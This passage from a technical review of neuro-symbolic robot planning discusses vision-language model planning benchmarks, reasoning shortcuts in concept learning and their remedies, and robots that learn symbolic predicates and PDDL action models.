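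Azirar and colleagues reran both of ViPlan's methods with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ran their own system, SYMBOLIZER, on the same tasks, which allows a partial comparison.

| Success with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, per cent | Blocks, simple | Blocks, medium | Blocks, hard | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM plans directly | 96 | 92 | 44 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
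| VLM answers yes/no questions for a planner | 80 | 20 | 0 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| SYMBOLIZER | 100 | 100 | 76 | 92 | 88 | 40 |

With this model, both of ViPlan's main findings reversed. Direct planning did better in Blocksworld, and supplying facts did better in the household, except on the hard tasks, where both methods failed completely. Azirar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Formatting problems might partly account for direct planning's near-total failure in the household, since Merler and colleagues traced some of their failures to plans that the software could not read. ViPlan's results seem to depend heavily on the choice of model, so they are not good evidence that symbolic planners suit Blocksworld but not household tasks.

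SYMBOLIZER's scores are the highest in the table, but its household scores don't measure vision, because in those tasks it received the scene as a written description instead of an image. It also relies on a simulator instead of an action model to compute the result of each action during the search. A robot in someone's kitchen would need an accurate simulation of that kitchen to plan this way. The Blocksworld scores are better evidence about vision, since the system read those scenes from images. In the simulated kitchen where Flash Lite's lists of facts scored 0.70, SYMBOLIZER solved 60 per cent of the tasks, against 40 per cent when the VLM planned directly.

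According to Albinhassan and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* that VLMs did substantially better at writing a planning problem in PDDL than at planning long tasks from start to finish. The models' main weakness was that they failed to extract all the relations between objects. Such omissions would be harder for an engineer to spot than false facts. The engineer can check a false fact in the log, such as open(cupboard), against the image, but to notice that on(lid, pan) is missing, they have to look at the image and think of the lid.

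### Questions without a definite answer

Some errors in ViPlan's household tasks may come from ambiguous questions rather than poor vision. Merler and colleagues suggest that judging whether one object is next to another, or within reach, takes some interpretation. One person might say a cup 30 centimetres from a kettle is next to it, while another might not. The simulator applies an exact rule that the VLM isn't given, so even a better VLM would have to guess it.

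Designers can reduce this problem by using another source instead of the camera where that source is better. A robot's control software has a model of its arm and can calculate whether the gripper can reach a cup at a given position. Sensors in the gripper can detect whether it is holding something. For doors, an engineer could replace the question "Is the cupboard open?" with a measurement of the gap, and count the cupboard as open when the gap is wider than the gripper. The robot could then also explain more usefully why it pulled at a door that was already ajar.

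## Right decisions from wrong concepts: reasoning shortcuts

When a VLM classified an open window as closed, the mistake led to a pointless action that an engineer could trace back to a false fact. Premise 1 also requires the meaning of each symbol to match its name, and a system can fail that requirement without ever making a wrong decision.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the problem, calls this a reasoning shortcut. Informally, a system takes one when its decisions are accurate and follow its rules, but it has linked its concepts to the wrong things.

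Reasoning shortcuts come from a common way of training, in which people label each image only with the right final decision because labeling every concept takes more work. A program applies fixed rules to the concepts that the network outputs and adjusts the network when the resulting decision is wrong. Training checks only the decisions, so the network can learn wrong concepts that still lead to right decisions.

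### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The standard example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network turns each camera image into two concepts, pedestrian and red light, and a rule turns the concepts into a decision. The training images are labeled only with the right decision, stop or go.

Suppose the network learns to output "red light" whenever it detects either a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian".

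| Scene | Concepts the network outputs | Decision | Explanation from those concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | none | go | There is no pedestrian and no red light |
| Red light only | red light | stop | The light is red |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | The light is red (false) |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | The light is red (true, but leaves out the pedestrian) |

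All four decisions are right, so testing the car's driving would reveal no errors. In the third scene, a passenger who asks why the car stopped gets a false answer. The answer is still faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the concept "red light" did produce the decision to stop.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes what could happen if engineers reused this network in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance is allowed to ignore red lights, so its rule is to go unless there is a pedestrian. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on even though the new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly.

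Formal safety checks can miss the error too. An engineer might use a verification program to prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. For this network, the proof would succeed trivially because the concept is never true.

The 2026 overview points out that a shortcut does no harm if people only need accurate decisions that comply with the rules. It matters when someone reuses the concepts under other rules or relies on them for an explanation. The argument that neuro-symbolic robots have explainable reasoning depends on using the concepts for explanation.

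### Counting the shortcuts

To define shortcuts formally, we can write each scene as a pair *g* = (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The rule β(*g*) gives "stop" if either value is 1 and "go" otherwise. The map α takes the true concepts to the ones the network outputs. The car above classifies a lone pedestrian as a red light, so α(1, 0) = (0, 1). The intended map leaves every pair unchanged.

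A map α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the intended map and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every map that satisfies this condition must map the clear road to (0, 0), the only pair that leads to "go". Each of the other three scenes leads to "stop" and can map to any of the three pairs that also lead to "stop". That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts.

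In general, each group of *M* concept combinations that lead to the same decision multiplies the count by *M* to the power *M*, provided the training data cover every combination and the network can learn any map. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, the three concepts make eight combinations. One leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop", so the count rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

These maps are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same scene. A network can also spread its confidence over several of them, so if two maps fit the data, infinitely many mixtures of them may fit as well.

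Training one network on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule removes most of the 26 shortcuts. In an emergency, the right decision is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so the decision labels that concept. A lone red light must now map to itself. Each of the two scenes with a pedestrian must map to a pair that includes one, but the network can still get the light wrong, so each scene has two options. That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps, of which three are shortcuts. With one of them, the car would stop for a pedestrian at a green light and explain that there was a pedestrian and a red light. Training can't correct this because neither rule depends on the light when a pedestrian is present.

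Engineers can also restrict which part of the image the network uses for each concept, so that it judges "pedestrian" only from the crossing and "red light" only from the traffic lights. The clear-road example then forces each output to be 0 when its object is absent. When a pedestrian appears alone, "red light" stays at 0, so "pedestrian" has to be 1 for the car to stop. A lone red light likewise forces "red light" to be 1. Only the intended mapping remains possible, even without the emergency rule.

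| What the training uses | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 27 | 26 |
| Ordinary rule, and no two scenes may share the same concepts | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary and emergency rules | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary rule and a label for "pedestrian" in every image | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary rule, with each concept judged from its own part of the image | 1 | 0 |

The last row depends on the training data containing all four scenes. If people in the recorded footage cross only when the cars have a red light, the red light accounts for every stop. A network that never outputs "pedestrian" then fits all the data, so two maps remain possible. A car using that network would not stop for a person who crossed while the car's light was green.

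In 2023, Marconato and colleagues traced reasoning shortcuts to four factors, all present in the driving example. The rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, and the data may leave out combinations that would distinguish the two. The training objective rewards only correct decisions, and the network is flexible enough to learn any of the unintended mappings.

### What right decisions can prove

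More data would not fix the problem, because under the ordinary rule all 27 maps fit even unlimited images of all four scenes equally well. In statistical terms, the driving concepts are not identifiable from decisions, meaning that unlimited data would not determine them uniquely.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues also shows that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, any system that fits the decisions perfectly has learned the true concepts. This assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that the rules assign a single decision to each combination of concepts. The program that applies the rules must also have a property called extremality. Roughly, if the network divides its confidence between two combinations that lead to different decisions, the program's confidence in its decision must be lower than if the network had put all its confidence in one. Common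 probabilistic methods have this property.

A second line of theory concerns how large the errors can be. According to one theorem in the overview, when some decision in the data fits more than one combination of concepts, an unrestricted network can have zero error on decisions and unlimited error on concepts. The error measure puts no upper limit on the penalty for confident mistakes.

The guarantee for concepts improves if the same network processes each of *k* inputs separately, such as the digits in a sum, and the rule gives a different answer for each value that all the inputs could share. As the decision error becomes small, the concept error is then at most on the order of the *k*-th root of the decision error. With two inputs and a 1 per cent decision error, the bound on the concept error is on the order of 10 per cent, so the guarantee for concepts is still much weaker than the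 one for decisions.

Adding two digits meets the condition, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. Deciding whether two binary digits are the same does not meet it, because two zeros and two ones both count as "the same", so a network can mistake every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 and still answer correctly.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

The theory shows that shortcuts can occur, but networks might still tend to learn the intended concepts. To test this, the 2023 study trained networks to add two handwritten digits and to decide whether three binary values contain an odd number of ones. The data for both tasks covered every combination of concepts. The researchers trained networks until 30 per method made nearly perfect decisions. All of these networks had learned shortcuts on the binary task, as had 83 to 100 per cent on addition, depending on the method. When the researchers made the networks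 process each input separately, none learned shortcuts on either task.

Separate processing was not enough when the training data lacked some combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the network again learns to add two handwritten digits, but it trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made of two even digits or two odd ones. The network can mistake even digits for odd ones and odd digits for even ones and still get these sums right, because different pairs can have the same sum, as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 do. One method had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on identifying the digits.

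The same researchers also used BDD-OIA, a more realistic test than digits. It is a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The rules state, for example, that a car that stops does not move forward, and that the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. The researchers used DeepProbLog, a system that guarantees decisions consistent with such rules.

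| What the system learned from | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Right actions, with a penalty for using few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Right actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the system was best or nearly best at choosing actions but worst at predicting the concepts meant to justify them. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was, so an explanation built from those predictions would be the same whatever was on the road.

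Shortcuts explain only part of the errors in the table. Even with concept labels, the F1 for concepts stayed near 60, so much of the shortfall has other causes, such as hard images or poor labels. For left turns, many images were wrongly labeled as lacking the relevant concepts. The formal definition of a shortcut also applies to systems that fit their training decisions as well as possible, and an F1 of 71 on test scenes leaves room for ordinary mistakes. The gap of about 21 points between training with and without concept labels is a better estimate of the damage from shortcuts than the full shortfall.

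Researchers now often measure reasoning shortcuts with rsbench, a set of adjustable tasks and metrics that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They found that learning good concepts is a "far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models.

### Finding a shortcut before it matters

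The most direct check is to label the concepts in a sample of images by hand and compare the labels with the network's output. For the car in the first table, this would reveal the error once the sample included a lone pedestrian. The check can miss an error if the sample lacks scenes that expose it.

Concept collapse measures one kind of error as the share of possible concept combinations that the network never outputs. The car in the first table uses two of four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A low score does not rule out shortcuts, because a network whose only error was swapping pedestrians and red lights would score 0, as a perfect network would.

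Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training, because the number of possible shortcuts depends on the rules and the coverage of the data. The countrss tool in rsbench writes the condition for a shortcut as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. It assumes that the network processes each object separately, since the formula would otherwise be far too large for current software.

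In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) instead check whether any shortcut exists. In one of their examples, a system has to match four images to the digits 0 to 3, using each digit once. The only other constraints are that the first and last images add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, so the seven unintended ones are shortcuts. Their program searches for such alternatives, and a second program adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains.

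They also prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that counting the shortcuts is harder still. Both tools need explicit constraints and a statement of the intended meanings. An engineer could check the rules of a small kitchen domain this way, but not a network trained end to end to move an arm.

Finally, engineers can train several networks on the same decisions and compare their concepts. If the networks disagree about what counts as a red light, at least one has learned the wrong meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

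### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts addresses the problem directly, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of them. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA allow about two million combinations in theory, although many cannot occur on a road. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling every image of just two digits, 4 and 9, helped little on its own.

Training on several tasks at once prevents shortcuts if the tasks separate the concepts. In a variant of the digit problem, networks that learned only to add scored 0 on the digits with all three methods the 2023 study tested, while networks that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8. But someone has to find a suitable second task, and a poor choice leaves shortcuts in place. For example, asking which of two digits is larger does not always determine the digits. Nobody yet has an efficient method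 for constructing tasks that remove all shortcuts.

Engineers can sometimes prevent a shortcut by adding a rule, for example that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever someone crossed at a green light. But if the rule is that two digits add up to a given sum, engineers can't add anything without changing arithmetic.

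Prototypes need far fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave the network one labelled image per concept. The network represents each image as a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of its examples' points. A new image gets the concept with the nearest prototype. The rules can still adjust the network during training, but each concept is tied to labelled examples that a person chose.

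They compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, using three ways of combining a network with rules. DeepProbLog applies the rules at every decision, Semantic Loss uses them only to penalise the network during training, and Logic Tensor Networks treat truth as a matter of degree.

| F1 for digits, out of 100 | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4 | 4 | 5 |
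| Network must be able to redraw the image from its concepts | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty for using few concepts | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| All three remedies above together | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Prototypes were the only remedy that worked with all three methods, but they require a labelled example of nearly every concept. In another task, about the shapes and colours of simple figures, DeepProbLog's score with prototypes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none.

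The results on real driving scenes were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts in BDD-OIA from 8 to 16 and cut concept collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The starting score is far below the 39.4 in the 2023 study, so the two sets of figures are not comparable, but 16 is still poor. The method requires the examples of each concept to form a neat visual group, as handwritten digits do, but a concept such as "obstacle" covers both a parked van and a fallen branch, and no single example can represent both. According to the 2026 overview, no remedy tried on BDD-OIA removed every shortcut.

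*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) makes prototypes easier to use by removing the need to design a new training penalty for every task. It also shows a shortcut in networks that judge whether small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits are valid. Without prototypes, two methods judged about 75 per cent of boards correctly but identified only about 30 per cent of digits. Sudoku's rules require the digits in a row to differ but don't depend on which digit is which, so a valid board stays valid if a network consistently swaps 1 and 4. With one labelled image per digit, the new method got 98.6 per cent of digits and 89.8 per cent of boards right.

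Processing each object separately, called disentanglement, needs no concept labels and was the most effective restriction in the driving count. It suits digits in separate images. In a street scene, software first has to find the region that contains the pedestrian, which is most of the work of detecting one. Engineers can use an existing object detector for this, but its mistakes then carry over into training.

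Engineers could also keep the learned concepts and rename them afterwards. This works if the network has only swapped names. Of the 26 shortcuts in the driving example, only one is a simple swap, in which the network calls each pedestrian a red light and each red light a pedestrian. The car in the first table has merged the two, so the best an engineer could do is rename "red light" to "reason to stop". The car's explanations would then be true, but a passenger would learn almost nothing from them, and the ambulance still could not use the concept.

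### Systems that signal doubt

If engineers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the concepts it affects. Ordinary training instead makes the system confident in them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, 2024) links shortcuts to overconfidence in the predicted concepts, so the car in the first table would probably be nearly certain of a red light that isn't there.

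The BEARS method trains several networks, rewards them for learning different concepts, and averages their outputs. If one network labels every hazard a red light and another labels every hazard a pedestrian, the average for a lone pedestrian gives each concept 0.5. Both labels still lead to "stop", so averaging doesn't make the decision worse. If the rules leave only one way to learn a third concept, such as "green light", the networks agree on it and the average stays near 0 or 1. A user can then see which concepts in an explanation to distrust, and an engineer who can label only a few examples can start with those concepts.

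Training one network to output 0.5 for both concepts would not work, because most systems treat the concepts in an image as independent to keep the calculation manageable. The probability that neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the system would give "go" a 25 per cent probability with a person in the road. Averaging several networks avoids this because each one predicts a combination that leads to "stop".

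The extra networks need more computing power, although the 2026 overview reports that five to ten are enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single, more flexible network and performed as well or better in tests. Neither method makes the explanation correct. A resident who asks why a robot stopped would learn that it detected a hazard but could not tell which kind.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

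In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules. A concept bottleneck model learns the rules as well as the concepts. One network turns the image into human-named concepts, and a simple final stage, often a weighted sum, turns the concepts into a decision. A person can read the weights to see which concepts mattered. Many of these models learn their concepts from labels, but labels are expensive, so some developers get the labels from a VLM or let the model find its own concepts.

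*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that learning the rules as well as the concepts gives a model more ways to go wrong. In one example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. It trains on pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can output 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, because the errors in the concepts and the rule cancel out. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

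They count a model as having the intended meanings if its concepts match the true ones apart from order and naming, and its rules correct for those differences. As with fixed rules, eliminating every deterministic shortcut guarantees this under certain conditions. But the usual remedies often failed in their experiments. Even when concept labels produced accurate concepts, the model did not necessarily learn the right rule.

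Concept bottleneck models are also prone to leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a model outputs 0.91 for "pedestrian" when it detects an adult and 0.97 when it detects a child. Both scores mean that a pedestrian is present, but the final stage can learn to brake harder at 0.97. An explanation that cites only "pedestrian" is then less faithful, even though the concept is correct, because it omits part of what determined the braking. Galván-López and colleagues note that the risk is greater when concept labels are scarce.

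A planner that uses true-or-false facts allows much less leakage, because it converts both scores to the same fact, "pedestrian present." The soft planner described earlier keeps graded values throughout, so it is more prone to leakage.

### When robots are at risk

The experiments above concern images and decisions, and most use toy tasks. For a robot, the danger of reasoning shortcuts is greatest when its detectors learn only from whether a task succeeded.

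Suppose a kitchen robot tries to take cups and records only whether each attempt worked. Its rule is that an attempt succeeds if the cupboard is open and the cup is within reach. Of the four combinations of these conditions, one leads to success and three to failure, so 27 maps from true to predicted combinations always give the right outcome. All but one of these maps are shortcuts, because they get the concepts wrong. The robot might learn to output "closed" for an open cupboard whenever the cup is too far back. If someone asked why it gave up, it would wrongly say that the cupboard was closed.

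A robot that follows a plan has some protection against reasoning shortcuts, because its action model works like a set of extra tasks. After open-door, open(cupboard) should be true. If the detector still outputs "closed" because the cup is out of reach, its output contradicts the action model, and training can use that error. Each additional action that changes or needs a fact makes it harder for the detector to learn the wrong meaning for that fact. Shortcuts can still occur when a task is symmetrical, such as when a robot only ever has to find two objects and put them in the same box, because its actions don't depend on which is which.

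The 2026 overview describes work by Umili and colleagues, who found this symmetry in simulated agents that learn from rewards. In one task, the agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. It can collect the two items in either order, so it can swap their names without losing any reward. An algorithm that searches for such swaps found extremely large numbers of shortcuts in the kinds of task that researchers commonly use. The shortcuts did not harm performance on the original task, but they can cause failures when the agent moves on to a task that needs only the gem.

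Detectors trained on direct labels avoid this cause of error because the rules don't affect what they learn. They can still learn an ordinary shortcut, like the network that reported "open" whenever shelves were visible. The 2023 study lists similar cases of image classifiers relying on watermarks, backgrounds or text printed on X-ray scans. More varied data can correct this kind of error, and one kitchen with glass doors is enough to expose it. With the car's ordinary rule, however, no number of street scenes can teach the detector to tell pedestrians from red lights.

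Pretrained VLMs, which supply the facts in most of the recent robots described here, also learn their concepts before they are combined with the robot's rules. According to the overview, their training on huge numbers of captioned pictures should work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. For example, "red" has to mean red to fit millions of captions. This is reasonable, but the overview also cites evidence that VLMs fail on some basic visual concepts. In the plant system of Stein and colleagues, the network started out pretrained, but training on plant names alone still left it with leaf descriptions that people rejected.

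A VLM can also use a word in a sense that is correct English but differs from the planner's, as with "next to" in ViPlan's household tasks. Because the VLM's meanings stay fixed, an engineer can find this mismatch by comparing its answers with the planner's definition of each predicate. The meanings no longer stay fixed if the VLM is trained further on task success alone, because that training rewards any change of meaning that leads to the right actions.

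## Learned predicates and learned action models

An engineer can compare a VLM's answers with the planner's definition of a predicate only if they understand that definition. A person wrote the kitchen file, but writing action models by hand is a bottleneck, so researchers increasingly let robots or language models produce them. Premise 2 requires the action model to be accurate and readable, but a learned model can be inaccurate or unreadable and still produce plans that work.

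### Symbols without names

One approach derives the planner's symbols from the robot's skills. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez had a robot learn from its own attempts the situations where each skill can start and those where it ends, and used these sets of situations as the symbols. A planner needs little else, because a plan works if each skill ends in a situation where the next one can start.

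For example, a kitchen robot might learn symbol 7 this way for its grasping skill. The symbol might be true when the cupboard is open, the cup is near the edge of the shelf, its handle faces outwards and no plate is in the way. No everyday word covers that combination. If someone asked why the robot had turned the cup round, it could answer only that turning the cup made symbol 7 true and that grasping requires symbol 7. That answer is no easier to interpret than DeepSym's bit patterns.

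LatPlan learns from images alone. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes its most developed form. The system trains on pairs of unlabelled images showing a scene before and after one action. One network compresses each image into a row of ones and zeros and learns to redraw the image from them. Another part sorts the changes into a limited number of actions and learns which bits each action requires and changes. Software then writes the result as an ordinary PDDL file. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 15 pieces, the planner Fast Downward used such a file to find a shortest possible solution of 14 moves.

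The predicates in that file are named z0 to z199. Action a1 requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, among other conditions, and makes z60 true. The file records the causal links between actions, since a later action may need z60, but nobody knows what z60 stands for. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019) acknowledges that the learned representation is "not directly verifiable through human knowledge".

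LatPlan can turn each planned state back into an image, and *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017), the first paper on the system, presents the resulting images as a plan that people can understand. The images let a person check where the tiles will go, but they don't show the reasons for each move. The system also needs retraining whenever someone adds an object, because its bits describe whole scenes.

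Unnamed symbols can also describe single objects and pairs of objects. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) collected 160,000 random pick-and-place moves by a simulated arm on a table with two to four blocks. A network learned to predict how each move shifts the blocks, passing the information through a layer of ones and zeros, as DeepSym does. The researchers then grouped moves that started from the same bits and took the most common result as the action's effect.

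Situations with the same bits can turn out differently, so the researchers also tried keeping every observed result and its frequency. Their software created 100 versions of the PDDL domain, each with one result per action drawn according to those frequencies, and collected the plans that Fast Downward found. The goals came from one to five random moves.

| Moves used to create the goal | Solved with the most common result only, per cent | Solved with all observed results, per cent |
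|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 34 | 44 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 |
| 5 | 22 | 29 |

Even the better version failed on more than a quarter of the one-move problems. According to Dogangun and colleagues, symbolic planning usually failed because the robot had not learned an action description covering the necessary change.

To make up for this, the researchers trained a second network that predicts block positions without rounding anything to ones and zeros. It simulates each plan before the arm moves. Plans that passed this check succeeded 94.2 per cent of the time. If none passes, the software searches for a plan with the second network alone, which is slower. The combined system solved about as many problems as the slow search by itself, and used symbols for about 60 per cent of them.

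In one example, the most frequent plan would have left a pink block out of line, so the system rejected it and used the next plan. The second network predicts positions in centimetres, so a robot could explain that choice in terms anyone would understand. In this system, the neural network therefore provides a more readable reason than the symbols do.

### Predicates that a VLM proposes

A VLM proposes predicates as words, so they come with names. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, used this to teach a four-legged Spot robot with an arm to tidy and wipe a table. They started with six demonstrations, photographed from the point of view of the person doing the task. In four, the person took an object off a table and then wiped the table with an eraser. In the other two, the person tipped an object out of a narrow bin and put it in another bin. The researchers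 also supplied the names of the skills and objects and a few starting predicates, including those needed to state the goals.

The VLM first receives the images and action names and lists every fact that might matter. For each fact, it must also give at least one synonym and one antonym, so for cooked(patty) it might add grilled(patty) and uncooked(patty). Software then removes facts about objects that don't exist and replaces the remaining object names with variables. This produced more than 100 predicates in most of the tasks.

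Next, the VLM labels every candidate as true, false or unknown in every image, and the software treats unknown as false. To improve accuracy, the VLM also receives the previous image, the labels it gave that image, and the name of the action taken between the two images.

A program can use these labels to work out an action model for any set of candidate predicates. It groups the occurrences of a skill that changed the same facts and records those changes as the effects. The preconditions are the facts that were true beforehand in at least 80 per cent of the occurrences, or 100 per cent in the real-world tests.

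Finally, the program chooses which predicates to keep, a step researchers count as part of "predicate invention". It repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves a planning score and stops when the gain becomes too small. *ExoPredicator* (2025), which uses a similar method, describes the score as high for sets of predicates that let the planner find plans like the successful demonstrations with little computation.

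For a new task, the VLM labels the new scene, a PDDL planner finds a plan, and the robot's existing skills carry it out. Athalye and colleagues compared this with a VLM that received the same demonstrations and planned directly. They counted a trial as a success if the method produced a correct plan.

| Real-world task | Learned predicates and a planner | VLM plans directly |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and wiping a table | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
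| Making juice with a juicer | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

In simulation, the method failed entirely when it skipped the selection step and kept all the proposed predicates. When the VLM chose the predicates itself, it kept redundant ones such as Raw alongside Cooked, and fewer tasks succeeded.

Athalye and colleagues found that every real-world failure came from the VLM misjudging a fact during the test. The rules were good enough for the test tasks. The VLMs were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

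The researchers also printed the rules their system had learned, and several are wrong as general statements.

| Learned rule | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Picking an object up off a table leaves the table clear | The table has two objects on it |
| Tipping out a bin puts one particular object on the floor | The bin contains other things |
| A cup must be plastic to go under the juicer's waste valve | The only clean cup is steel |
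| The juicer's lid must be closed before a cup goes under the juice valve | Someone wants to place the cup first |

Most of these probably reflect accidents of the demonstrations. When the person cleared the table, it held only one object. With two objects on the table, the planner could have the robot pick up the first one, fetch the eraser and wipe around the second. If asked why, the robot would say the table was clear because it had picked up the first object. It could avoid this mistake by rechecking the facts after each action, as Spot did in some of the real-world runs.

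The rule about bins has the same fault as the briefcase model that left out the paycheck. An engineer who reads any of these rules can find the mistake quickly, which is an advantage over z60.

### Learning which conditions are necessary

Every action in those demonstrations succeeded, so they contain no evidence about which conditions an action needs. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot collects this evidence by trial and error. It starts with nearly empty action descriptions, plans with them, and records which actions succeed and which fail. A VLM then proposes predicates, partly by comparing situations where an action succeeded with situations where it failed.

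Each predicate is a short Python program that can read sensors, query a VLM, or combine other predicates. The program for Holding returns false if the gripper's fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the block and the gripper and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding the block. In one run on a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds of learning. It kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates.

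Liang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with more objects than in training. It solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates. It beat a reinforcement learning method and a VLM that planned directly.

They also explain a flaw in the usual way of learning preconditions, which is to keep every fact that was true each time an action succeeded. When a robot learns to make one cup of coffee, the kettle is always in the machine just before the robot pours, so the method makes this a precondition of pouring. When the robot has to fill several cups, it puts the kettle back in the machine before each one. This nearly doubles the length of the plan, and with enough cups the planner fails.

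Their alternative looks for the simplest preconditions that separate successes from failures. Leaving out some detail, each set of preconditions gets the score

score = (attempts classified correctly ÷ all attempts) − α × (number of preconditions)

where α is a small constant. Suppose the robot has taken a cup from a cupboard ten times, and the door happened to be open each time. Let α be 0.01 and count only the precondition open(cupboard), since the others cost the same either way.

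| Attempts so far | Score without open(cupboard) | Score with open(cupboard) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes with the door open | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus 1 failure with the door closed | 0.91 | 0.99 |

After ten successes, the simplest rule does not require the door to be open. One collision is enough to add that precondition, provided that the VLM has proposed a predicate for open doors and labels it correctly.

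The older method would have kept open(cupboard) from the start, along with anything else that was true all ten times, such as the kettle being off. It therefore tends to learn too many preconditions, while the simplest-rule method tends to learn too few until something fails. An unnecessary precondition usually wastes time, but a missing one can lead the robot to break a cup, so trial and error suits a simulator better than a real kitchen.

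Sometimes the VLM proposes the right predicate but cannot tell whether it holds. In one task, some blocks were too heavy to lift. The VLM proposed predicates for wood and metal, but could not reliably distinguish the two materials in the simulator's images. The researchers switched to white and black blocks, which did not help, and then to green and red ones, which did. A robot that learned this way might explain that it cannot lift a block because of the block's colour. That rule works in the simulator, but repainting a block would make it false.

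### A missing precondition in the cup errand

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to take cups only from open cupboards and its rule leaves out the door:

```
(:action take
    :parameters (?x - item ?c - container)
    :precondition (and (in ?x ?c) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?x)
                 (not (in ?x ?c))
                 (not (hand-empty))))
```

Today the cupboard is closed. The initial state contains `in(cup, cupboard)` and `hand-empty`, so the planner can apply `take` immediately. It returns a two-step plan to take the cup and place it on the table. A validator accepts the plan because every precondition in the file holds, but none of them requires the cupboard to be open, so the gripper hits the door when the robot executes the plan.

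When someone asks why the robot did not open the cupboard first, it answers that taking a cup requires only that the cup is in the cupboard and the hand is empty, and both were true. The answer is faithful, since the planner used exactly that rule. It also sounds certain, because a PDDL rule does not show how much evidence supports it, so a rule the robot has tested ten times looks the same as one an engineer has checked.

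The earlier robot that hit a door had classified the cupboard as open, and an engineer could find the false fact by looking at the image. This time, every fact in the log matches the image, so an engineer who checks only the facts might blame the arm. To find the real cause, the engineer has to read the rule for take and notice that a condition is missing. This is harder than noticing a wrong condition, but still quick in a file with three actions.

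### PDDL written by a language model

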